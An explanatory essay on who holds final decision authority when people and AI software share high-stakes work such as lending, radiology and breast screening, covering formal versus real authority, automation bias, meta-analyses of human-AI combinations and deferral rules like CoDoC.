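# Who makes the final decision when people and AI systems share regulated, high-stakes work

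## What it means to have the final say

Final decision authority is the power to settle a case so that the outcome takes effect without anyone else's approval. In medicine, the courts, aviation, insurance and lending, that power has traditionally belonged to a licensed or otherwise accountable person, such as a radiologist, a judge, a pilot or a loan officer. Software in all of these fields now estimates risks and sorts cases, and in some places it settles them outright. Lawmakers and employers have responded in part with reserved decisions, which a law or workplace rule requires a person to make. Whether such rules do any good depends on whether gains found in experiments hold up under ordinary working conditions and whether the person's final say improves outcomes.

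### One loan application, five arrangements

A small business applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has a program that estimates the chance of default from the applicant's accounts and payment history. The bank could use the same program, unchanged, in any of the following roles.

| Position of the software | What happens to the application | Who has final decision authority |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The program shows a score; a loan officer approves or refuses | The officer |
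| Sorter | The program sends safe-looking applications to one officer and doubtful ones to two | The officers |
| Second vote | The program and an officer each assess the application; a senior officer settles disagreements | The program and officer jointly if they agree, otherwise the senior officer |
| Sole decider subject to veto | The program's answer takes effect at the end of the day unless an officer stops it | The program, unless the officer steps in |
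| Sole decider | The program's answer takes effect at once | The program |

Real arrangements are messier than the table. Under deferral, for example, the program settles the clear cases alone and passes the rest to an officer, so it is the sole decider for some applicants and an adviser for others. A bank could also let the program approve loans but never refuse them. Sorting can influence decisions even though officers still sign everything, because it affects how long they spend on each file. Officers will probably follow the score more often when they spend thirty seconds on a file than when they spend an hour.

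None of this makes the program a lender in law. The bank keeps the right to lend and has only chosen how to use it. The right to decide is therefore distinct from control over the outcome, and economists have a name for each kind of authority.

### The right to decide and control over the outcome

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The paper is about companies, where a board may formally control executives who in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. If she has investigated the options herself, she picks the one she prefers. If she has not, she does better to accept the subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough, because an uninformed choice could be worse.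 Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to a lack of information rather than a sign of laziness.

The algebra is short. Let *B* be the value to the superior of her preferred option, *E* the probability that she learns enough to judge for herself, and *e* the probability that the subordinate has found something worth proposing. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite option. Her expected payoff is

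*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of investigating, which climbs ever more steeply. The first term covers the cases she decides herself and the second the cases she waves through. A little more investigation gains her *B* and loses her *e*α*B*, so she goes on looking until the extra cost equals (1 − *e*α)·*B*.

When software takes the subordinate's place, α has to stand for how well its output serves the officer's purpose, because software has no career to advance. If the program always produces an answer (*e* = 1), examining the file properly is worth half of *B* to the officer when α is 0.5, but only a twentieth when α is 0.95. The better the program, the less effort a rational officer puts into examining files, and the larger the share of cases that the program in effect controls, even though she still signs every one.

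Aghion and Tirole found that superiors also lose control when they oversee too many activities, must decide urgently, or share oversight with several others. All of these conditions occur in clinics and courts. A doctor who signs 200 prescription renewals in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The doctor has formal authority over all 200, but probably has real authority over no more than a few. This is why people call for meaningful review, in which someone examines the specific case and has the time, information and power to change the result before it takes effect.

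There is still little research on who decides in workplaces with AI. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on technology and work and found that 14 directly addressed how decision authority is allocated, while 87 addressed psychosocial effects. Most of the 120 concern "Industry 5.0", a programme centred on manufacturing, so the count is a poor guide to medicine or law. Espinal Maya also borrows the terms formal and real authority but applies them to AI oddly, treating superior information as a reason to give the AI formal authority and the worker's contextual judgment as real authority. In the original model, information gives real authority to whichever party has it.

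### From a list of strengths to levels of automation

Engineers and psychologists had approached the division of work differently, by asking which tasks suit a machine. In 1951 ten psychologists wrote a research plan for American air traffic control, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. The plan, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), compared people with the machines of the day. People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing, and doing many things at once.

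The 1951 group was more careful than later engineers, who often took the list as an instruction to give each task to whichever side does it better. The group warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do. It also thought that people make poor monitors, because long inactivity leaves them bored and inattentive, and proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute this. The group added that a person who is to take over in an emergency must have followed the situation beforehand, and that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should have the authority to decide.

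Much later automation has taken the opposite approach. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that even highly automated systems need people, and that the usual design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. The loan officer with a veto is in a similar position. Most files require no action, and the few that do look much like the rest.

Several of the six human advantages on the Fitts list have disappeared or are at least in doubt. In 1951 no one had built a machine that reasoned inductively, drawing general principles from masses of data. Software trained on examples now does this routinely, and it also perceives patterns in scans and recalls relevant text from very large stores. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a scientific theory whose core regularity has held up, namely that people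 automate a task when a machine surpasses them at it. That may well be right about automation in general, but it doesn't help a legislator much, because a rule that reserves a decision for people on the ground that they are better at it loses its justification once a machine surpasses them.

De Winter and Dodou attribute to Sidney Dekker and David Woods the deeper objection that human strengths are not fixed either. When a machine takes over part of a job, the person's remaining work changes, creating new strengths and new weaknesses. A radiologist who stops reading easy scans, for example, may get better at hard ones by concentrating on them or worse at all of them through lack of practice. A comparison made before the change cannot show which will happen.

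In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation instead of treating control as either human or automatic. They wrote about remotely operated underwater vehicles, but the scale has since been used far outside that field. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

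The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for final decision authority. The difference on a screen may be a single button, but if the operator is distracted or away, the action is blocked at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

A single scale still treats a decision as one step. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed setting a separate level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the loan example, a bank might automate the scoring and almost all of the record collection, leave approval to an officer, and let a payment system release the money. A rule that reserves "the decision" for a person typically covers only the third function. But whoever chose which records to collect and how to reduce them to one number has shaped the outcome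 before the officer opens the file, so much of the real authority may lie in the analysis even though the officer formally decides.

### How people go wrong with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A pharmacist commits an error of commission by dispensing the suggested dose although the chart records kidney failure, and an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

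Wrong suggestions from an AI system can greatly reduce the accuracy of the professionals who have the final say. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. There was no real product, and the experimenters chose how often the suggestions would be wrong, so the figures show how strongly professionals can respond to advice but don't predict how many errors a hospital should expect.

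Elsewhere, AI advice has swayed people far less. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which pathology experts judged, with AI support, whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below a threshold. The experts changed their judgment to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, which were about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting errors worse.

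Under-reliance is the opposite fault: rejecting or discounting machine advice that is right, as when a nurse silences a genuine alarm because the last five were false. Both faults can appear in studies published about a year apart. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. It also cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, which found low reliance on AI overall and high self-reliance. The two studies differ in profession, task and kind of advice, and it would be rash to assume that a given workplace will show only one fault.

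### Two kinds of accuracy

To tell whether a person's involvement helps, researchers need to count two sorts of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or a reader catches. If 10 of 1,000 people scanned have cancer and the reader flags 9 of them, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy or harmless cases that the reader correctly clears. If the reader clears 891 of the 990 healthy people, specificity is also 90%, and the remaining 99 get a false alarm. (Of the 108 people flagged, then, only 9 are ill.)

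Changing who may overrule whom can change the error rates, even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose that a doctor and a program each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that their errors are independent. If a flag from either one is enough to call a patient back, the pair catches 99% of cancers but also calls back 19% of healthy patients. If both must flag the patient, the pair calls back only 1% of healthy patients but misses 19% of cancers. A doctor who can veto the program's alarms therefore has a very different power from one who can veto its all-clears, though a rulebook might describe either as human oversight.

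A doctor who has already seen the program's answer and leans towards it repeats some of its mistakes, so the second opinion is less useful than a calculation that assumes independent judgments would indicate.

### Why keep a person in charge

People give three main reasons for reserving a decision for a person. A person may catch the software's errors. A person can answer for the result to a court, a licensing board or a patient's family. And a person can show respect to those who bear the consequences, for example by listening to an explanation the form has no field for and changing the decision because of it.

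In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) develop the first two under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They would let AI settle low-risk routine matters alone, require supervision at moderate risk, and leave high-risk decisions to people. They also insist that the person's choice must shape the outcome. If a physician disputes a diagnosis, for example, the system must allow the correction, and the corrected result must take effect.

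Requiring human control when stakes are high addresses the concern for responsibility well, but the concern for errors less well. If the software is more accurate than the person, letting the person overrule it is worst when stakes are high, unless the person can tell bad recommendations from good ones. Researchers can test this by comparing the person alone, the software alone and the two together. The comparison shows whether there is augmentation (the person does better with the software than without it) or synergy (the pair does better than either alone).

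No such trial can test the other two reasons. Even if a program made no errors, it would still be unclear who owes an explanation to a defendant in jail, or who pays when the next version does make an error. Answerability, however, requires real authority. The doctor with 18 seconds per renewal can be sued but had little chance to prevent the harm, and a patient has hardly been heard if the reviewer who receives their objection has no power to act on it. Someone who defends reserving a decision for a person on these grounds may also have to accept less accurate decisions, and should be willing to estimate how many more cancers would be missed or good loans refused.

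## Experiments on people deciding with algorithmic advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) statistically pools the results of experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested people alone, software alone and the two together, so the meta-analysis can distinguish synergy from augmentation. Most of the programs tested are far weaker than current ones, so its averages are out of date, though the pattern behind them has lasted.

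### The pooled result

A paper qualified if it was in English, described an original experiment, reported numerical results for all three arrangements, and gave enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met these criteria. They contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which yielded 370 separate comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the software's input. The results therefore concern software as an adviser and provide little evidence about vetoes or sole deciders.

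Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured error or quality. Vaccaro and colleagues put the results on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

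People with software did better than people alone, which is augmentation. The *g* was 0.64, or 6.4 points on that exam. But the combination did worse than whichever party did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average there was no synergy, and the experimenters would have got better results by leaving the task to the better party. The first figure may be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which software helps people. They found no such signs for the second figure.

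The average conceals large differences between experiments.

| Comparisons included | *g* against the better party alone |
|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open-ended content) | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| Software better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than software alone | +0.46 |

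Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation tasks, so the evidence of gains there is limited. The last two rows matter more for licensed work, which consists largely of choosing among fixed options. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate these rows with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a program that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the program, still below the program's own 73%. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the program, better than either people or the program alone.

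Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. That is plausible, but part of the pattern follows from arithmetic.

### How often the person must pick the right side

Suppose a person is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 720 and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the remaining 260, and the software is right in 180 of those and the person in 80.

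If the person has the final say, she sees both answers, accepts those on which they agree, and picks the right answer in a share *r* of the disagreements. She then gets 720 + 260*r* cases right. She beats her unaided score of 800 if *r* exceeds 80/260, or 31%, and the software's 900 if *r* exceeds 180/260, or 69%. If she settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, she scores 850 on average. Augmentation without synergy, the average result of the meta-analysis, can therefore arise even when people cannot tell which advice to trust.

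If she always follows the software, she scores 900. Each correct override adds one case to that score and each mistaken override removes one, so she beats the software only if more than half of her overrides are correct. Because she is right in only 31% of all disagreements, she can't beat the software by overriding it every time she disagrees, and has to choose when to do so.

Correlated errors raise the threshold. A doctor's and a program's errors may be correlated because both misread blurred images, for example, or because the program learned from labels that doctors supplied. In the table, the two accuracies stay at 80% and 90%, and only the number of cases both get wrong changes.

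| Cases both get wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Software right in | Share of disagreements the person must get right to beat the software | Best possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent errors) | 260 | 180 | More than 69% | 980 |
| 60 | 180 | 140 | More than 78% | 940 |
| 80 | 140 | 120 | More than 86% | 920 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Impossible | 900 |

In the bottom row, the person is never right when the software is wrong, so her final say can only do harm. The more accurate the software is, the larger the share of disagreements she must settle correctly to do as well as the software alone. If their errors are independent and the software is right 97% of the time, that share is 89%.

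Information that only the person has helps her in one of two ways. If it makes her more accurate before she sees the advice, the threshold falls, reaching 50% when she and the software are both 90% accurate. If her accuracy stays at 80%, the threshold stays at 69%, but the information may help her choose when to override the software. Suppose that in 60 of the 260 disagreements she knows something missing from the software's data, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week, and she is right in 50 of those 60. If she overrides the software in those 60 cases and follows it in the other 200, she settles 220 disagreements correctly, or 85%, and scores 940.

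Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, supply the figures for a check against real decisions. They analysed ten datasets of yes-or-no judgments, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists looking for growths in the bowel. People and software disagreed in about a third of cases. The software was right in 21% of all cases while the person was wrong, and the reverse held in 13%, so people needed to settle about 62% of disagreements correctly to beat the software. They switched to correct advice only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Together these figures come to about 52% of disagreements settled correctly, barely better than a coin toss. (This pools ten quite different tasks, and in some of them people with advice did beat the software.)

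People in these datasets mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. This habit could explain why the results for hotel reviews and birds differed, even if people's judgment was equally good in both tasks. When people are better than the software, they match the benchmark by keeping their own answers, and any well-chosen switch to the software's answer puts them above it. They fall below the benchmark if they keep most of their own answers when the software is better.

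Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having a second person, unaware of the software's answer, break the tie when the first person and the software disagree. In the worked example, a second person who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors would bring the score to 928 without having to judge any advice. In the ten datasets, this procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. But when the software was wrong in a disagreement, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, which suggests that people often get the same cases wrong as the software. The procedure also needs a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the task.

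In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 participants who saw only a program's prediction were more accurate than the program, although a few people in any such group would beat it by luck. A smaller share of participants beat the program when they also read explanations written to be highly persuasive.

### Feedback and newer models

Perhaps people can't tell good advice from bad because experimenters have given them no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis found out the correct answers as they worked. Only ten papers included conditions in which they did. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

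The average *g* against the better party was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the software also explained its answers, where *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This is plausible, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can persuade someone who never learns that it was wrong. But the 0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback alone, so the ten papers with feedback may simply have used more favourable tasks. Those tasks included beer reviews, law-school admission questions, basketball predictions and baggage X-rays.

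Even if feedback works, many professions can't supply it promptly. A loan officer never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a radiologist may hear about a missed tumour years later, if at all. AI assistance can also stop improving people's accuracy once they become more skilled, as happened with raters in the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Dividing the work between people and AI according to confidence still produced better results than either alone.

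In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, the project had pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), so more capable software has not closed the gap. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself, and removing outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two meta-analyses have almost no papers in common, and they agree on the direction of both effects.

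Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The earlier meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to settle the matter. The later association is stronger, but it doesn't establish that dividing the work improved the results, since experimenters may divide the work precisely where a good division is obvious.

Teams of people and AI systems can achieve synergy even when the people are much weaker than the software overall. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering experiment, people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right, while the teams got 81.7%. Always picking the best AI on the team for each question would have yielded about three quarters. People rarely overruled the software, with only 7.7% of final answers differing from both of the AI answers available to them.

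### Radiologists and a chest X-ray program

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professionals and measured how they weighed advice against their own reading. The experiment was done by July 2023, when they issued a first version of the paper. It involved 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 324 past cases from Stanford's health system.

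The experimenters showed radiologists a chest X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used no clinical history. For each possible finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, then decided whether to recommend follow-up.

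Most of the 227 radiologists read X-rays of different patients under the different conditions. In a second version, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier predictions. In a third, 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two versions let the experimenters compare a radiologist's judgments of the same X-ray with and without advice.

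Agarwal and colleagues judged who was right by averaging the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. This standard reflects expert agreement and doesn't prove disease, but many chest conditions have no definitive test. The main analysis covers two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lungs, and an abnormality of the heart or the central chest.

The program alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. The radiologists did use the predictions, since the average gap between their estimates and the program's shrank by 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the program was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the program was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the gap between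 the radiologists' estimates and the expert standard by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the program lacked, which is when joint decisions should improve accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how people revise their beliefs. It uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and takes logarithms so that separate pieces of evidence can be added up. The version that best matched the radiologists' behaviour was approximately

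*new log-odds* = 0.88 × *own log-odds* + 0.26 × *evidence from the AI*.

An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only the new part of the AI's evidence. If a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program supplies wholly new evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by eight, the correct answer is odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights she arrives at about 34%, which is severe under-reliance on the AI.

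Under-reliance alone could not have made anyone worse, however. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone who only gives too little weight to good evidence still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the program's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the program gives a 30% chance of disease. She takes this as support because 30% is high for an average patient. But if the program usually gives 70% for shadows that look this suspicious to her, 30% is evidence against disease, and she should lower her estimate. When the program's predictions were between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

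This is why Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case to either the program or a radiologist. When the program was confident that a finding was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction, and when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without the prediction. Assisted readings also took about as long as unassisted ones, so the lost accuracy was not offset by saved time. The best arrangement they could calculate, a form of deferral, rarely used assisted radiologists. For lung opacity, even if a missed diagnosis was assumed to be extremely harmful, it sent only about half of the cases to a radiologist, most of them without the prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, it reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a reading costs.

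The recommendation assumes that radiologists will keep making the same mistakes. When the calculation was repeated with ideal reasoners, many more cases went to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, so effective training would weaken the argument for having radiologists and the AI work separately. The calculation also treats one finding at a time and leaves out what might change if radiologists knew they were receiving only the AI's doubtful cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four experimenters, has since suggested a compromise, according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Either plan would give software final decision authority over a large share of patients, which raises questions of law and responsibility as well as accuracy.

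### Do the results carry over to professional work?

Much of this evidence may not apply to doctors or judges. Berger, Burton and colleagues found that all 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis came from artificial laboratory or online settings in which participants did one task at a time. Many participants were crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs for pay. They did not risk losing a licence, and mistakes on tasks such as judging hotel reviews harmed nobody. *AutoAnalysis* reports that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is some evidence that these differences matter.

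But professional training does not seem to remove the problem. The 227 radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford staff who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some of them an accuracy bonus made no significant difference. Very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also lost much of their accuracy when the supposed AI was wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found the same reluctance to accept correct advice in all ten of their datasets, including those with medical specialists.

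Trials with language models show a similar gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on written descriptions of complex kidney cases and counted an answer as correct if its top three diagnoses included the right one. It also summarises two earlier trials of general diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues.

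| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrology | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who gave the first opinion | 90% |
| Goh and colleagues | Baseline | 2 points higher, not significant | 16 points higher |

The gain in the nephrology trial was probably so large partly because the control group had no other reference material to consult. Algorithmic advice can also save time. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a diagnostic language model certified in the European Union reduced the time doctors needed for each case but didn't change their accuracy.

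These trials address the objection about lay participants better than the objection about artificial conditions. A written case gives the clinician and the AI the same facts, which removes much of the private information that would help the clinician decide when to insist on her own view if she disagrees with the AI. In a real clinic, she could examine the patient or ask another question, but she could also be tired, interrupted and behind schedule. Experiments on written cases can't show which of these influences is stronger.

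epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports that the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors cite the 106 experiments to argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in five tasks, including diagnosis and the management of chronic disease. Nearly all their medical evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care. They exempt radiology on the ground that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there, although the chest X-ray experiment suggests that it can beat most of them on some findings. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay involved because health care concerns people,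 and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right, but his argument does not address whether a physician's involvement makes the diagnosis more accurate.

Vaccaro and colleagues themselves give a better reason for caution, which is that a person may be worth keeping if she prevents rare but very serious errors, even where software is more accurate on average. Few of these experiments could detect such a benefit. If software makes a catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 cases, a set of 324 X-rays has about a 72% chance of containing no such mistake.

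## Breast screening where software chooses which scans doctors read

Screening programmes invite healthy women to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every one to three years. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every scan. In southern Sweden the second reader sees the first one's conclusion, while in Norway and Copenhagen the two work independently. If the readers find something suspicious, they may recall the woman for further images, an ultrasound or a biopsy. Before that, difficult or disputed cases usually go to a consensus meeting or to another reader for arbitration.

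Most of the effort of reading screening scans goes into clearing healthy women. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 second readings. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Software could reduce the work by scoring each scan for risk and sending low-scoring scans to one reader, or to none. A doctor still makes the final decision about every woman if one reader sees the low-scoring scans, but if no one reads them, the software makes the final decision about the women it clears.

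It takes years to find out whether such sorting harms anyone, because programmes have to count interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled scan. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow so fast that they were not yet visible at screening, some do not show up on mammograms at all, and readers missed the others. Programmes count them because a higher detection rate is weak evidence by itself, since it may come from finding small tumours that would never have caused trouble.

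### When the software should keep a case

The standard rule for deferral compares costs. The software should keep a case if

*expected cost of the software's errors* < *expected cost of the person's errors* + *cost of the person's time*.

Under this rule, software should pass a case to a doctor if the doctor would be more accurate by enough to justify the time, however accurate the software is. Otherwise, it should keep the case, even if it is slightly less accurate than the doctor.

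For a scan that the software would clear, its only possible error is a missed cancer. Let *p* be the probability of cancer given the software's score, *M* the cost of a missed cancer and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that a radiologist would catch a share *s* of cancers and wrongly recall a share *f* of healthy women, and that her time costs *c*. The software's expected error cost is *pM*, and hers is *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fF*. The software should therefore clear the scan unread if

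*p·s·M* < (1 − *p*)·*f·F* + *c*.

The left side is the harm she would prevent by finding cancers, and the right side is the burden of the false alarms and time her reading would involve.

This example measures every cost in minutes of a radiologist's time. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026), a reading takes one minute and the examination of a recalled woman takes an hour. So *c* is 1 and *F* is 60, excluding the woman's worry and inconvenience. The cancer rates below are close to those that radiologists found in a Swedish trial, and the false-alarm rates are assumptions.

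| Software's score | Cancers a reader finds per 10,000 scans | False alarms per 10,000 scans | Minutes spent on reading and false alarms | Leave unread if a missed cancer costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 40 | 12,400 | 103 hours |
| Middling | 47 | 300 | 28,000 | 10 hours |

If the penalty for a missed cancer is set at 100 hours, the software should handle low-scoring scans itself and send middle-scoring ones to doctors. At 200 hours, it should send both. Doubling this penalty halves the cancer rate at which a doctor should read a scan. Doubling the penalty for a false alarm raises the missed-cancer penalty at which doctors should read low-scoring scans from 103 hours to 123, because a scan that no doctor reads cannot cause a false alarm.

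Someone has to choose *M*, because the formula does not determine it. A delayed diagnosis is not always fatal, and radiologists might find more cancers by spending the same time examining women with lumps, so a hundred hours of their time per cancer may be too much, even if it sounds reasonable.

### From the reject option to CoDoC

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, trace this principle to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Under Chow's "reject option", the machine declines a case whenever its expected loss exceeds a fixed threshold. That threshold has to account for everything that happens next, including the doctor's errors. A fixed threshold is adequate if the doctor is equally good at reading all scans, but not if she struggles with the same ones as the machine, because handing those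 over takes her time and gains little.

Later researchers therefore included the person in the calculation. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with treating deferral as a way to make the person and the machine together more accurate and fairer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a way to train the predictor and the deferral rule jointly. Given enough data, this method finds the best combination. Software trained this way can neglect the cases doctors handle well and concentrate on the others.

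Hospitals, however, mostly buy diagnostic software that they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes a rule for deciding when such a product should defer to clinicians. Google and DeepMind researchers built the rule, called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which uses only the product's confidence score. From past cases with known outcomes, CoDoC estimates how often the product and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. The user sets how heavily missed cases count relative to false alarms, and CoDoC defers at the scores where clinicians do better under that weighting.

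The main difficulty is that screening data contain few cancers. The British data used to fit CoDoC included 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, and many cut-offs fit so few cancers equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few cases cannot determine the cut-offs by chance.

On scans of 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, detected as many cancers, and needed 66% less work from clinicians. But the scans dated from 2012 to 2015, and the doctors had read them at the time; CoDoC only chose, years later, whether to count their answer or the software's. Google DeepMind (2023) itself described the medical settings as hypothetical. Choosing between doctor and software can help only if the software's confidence score indicates which of them is more likely to be right about a scan. With chest X-rays for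 tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial products, but for the other two no rule based on confidence scores could have achieved a significant gain.

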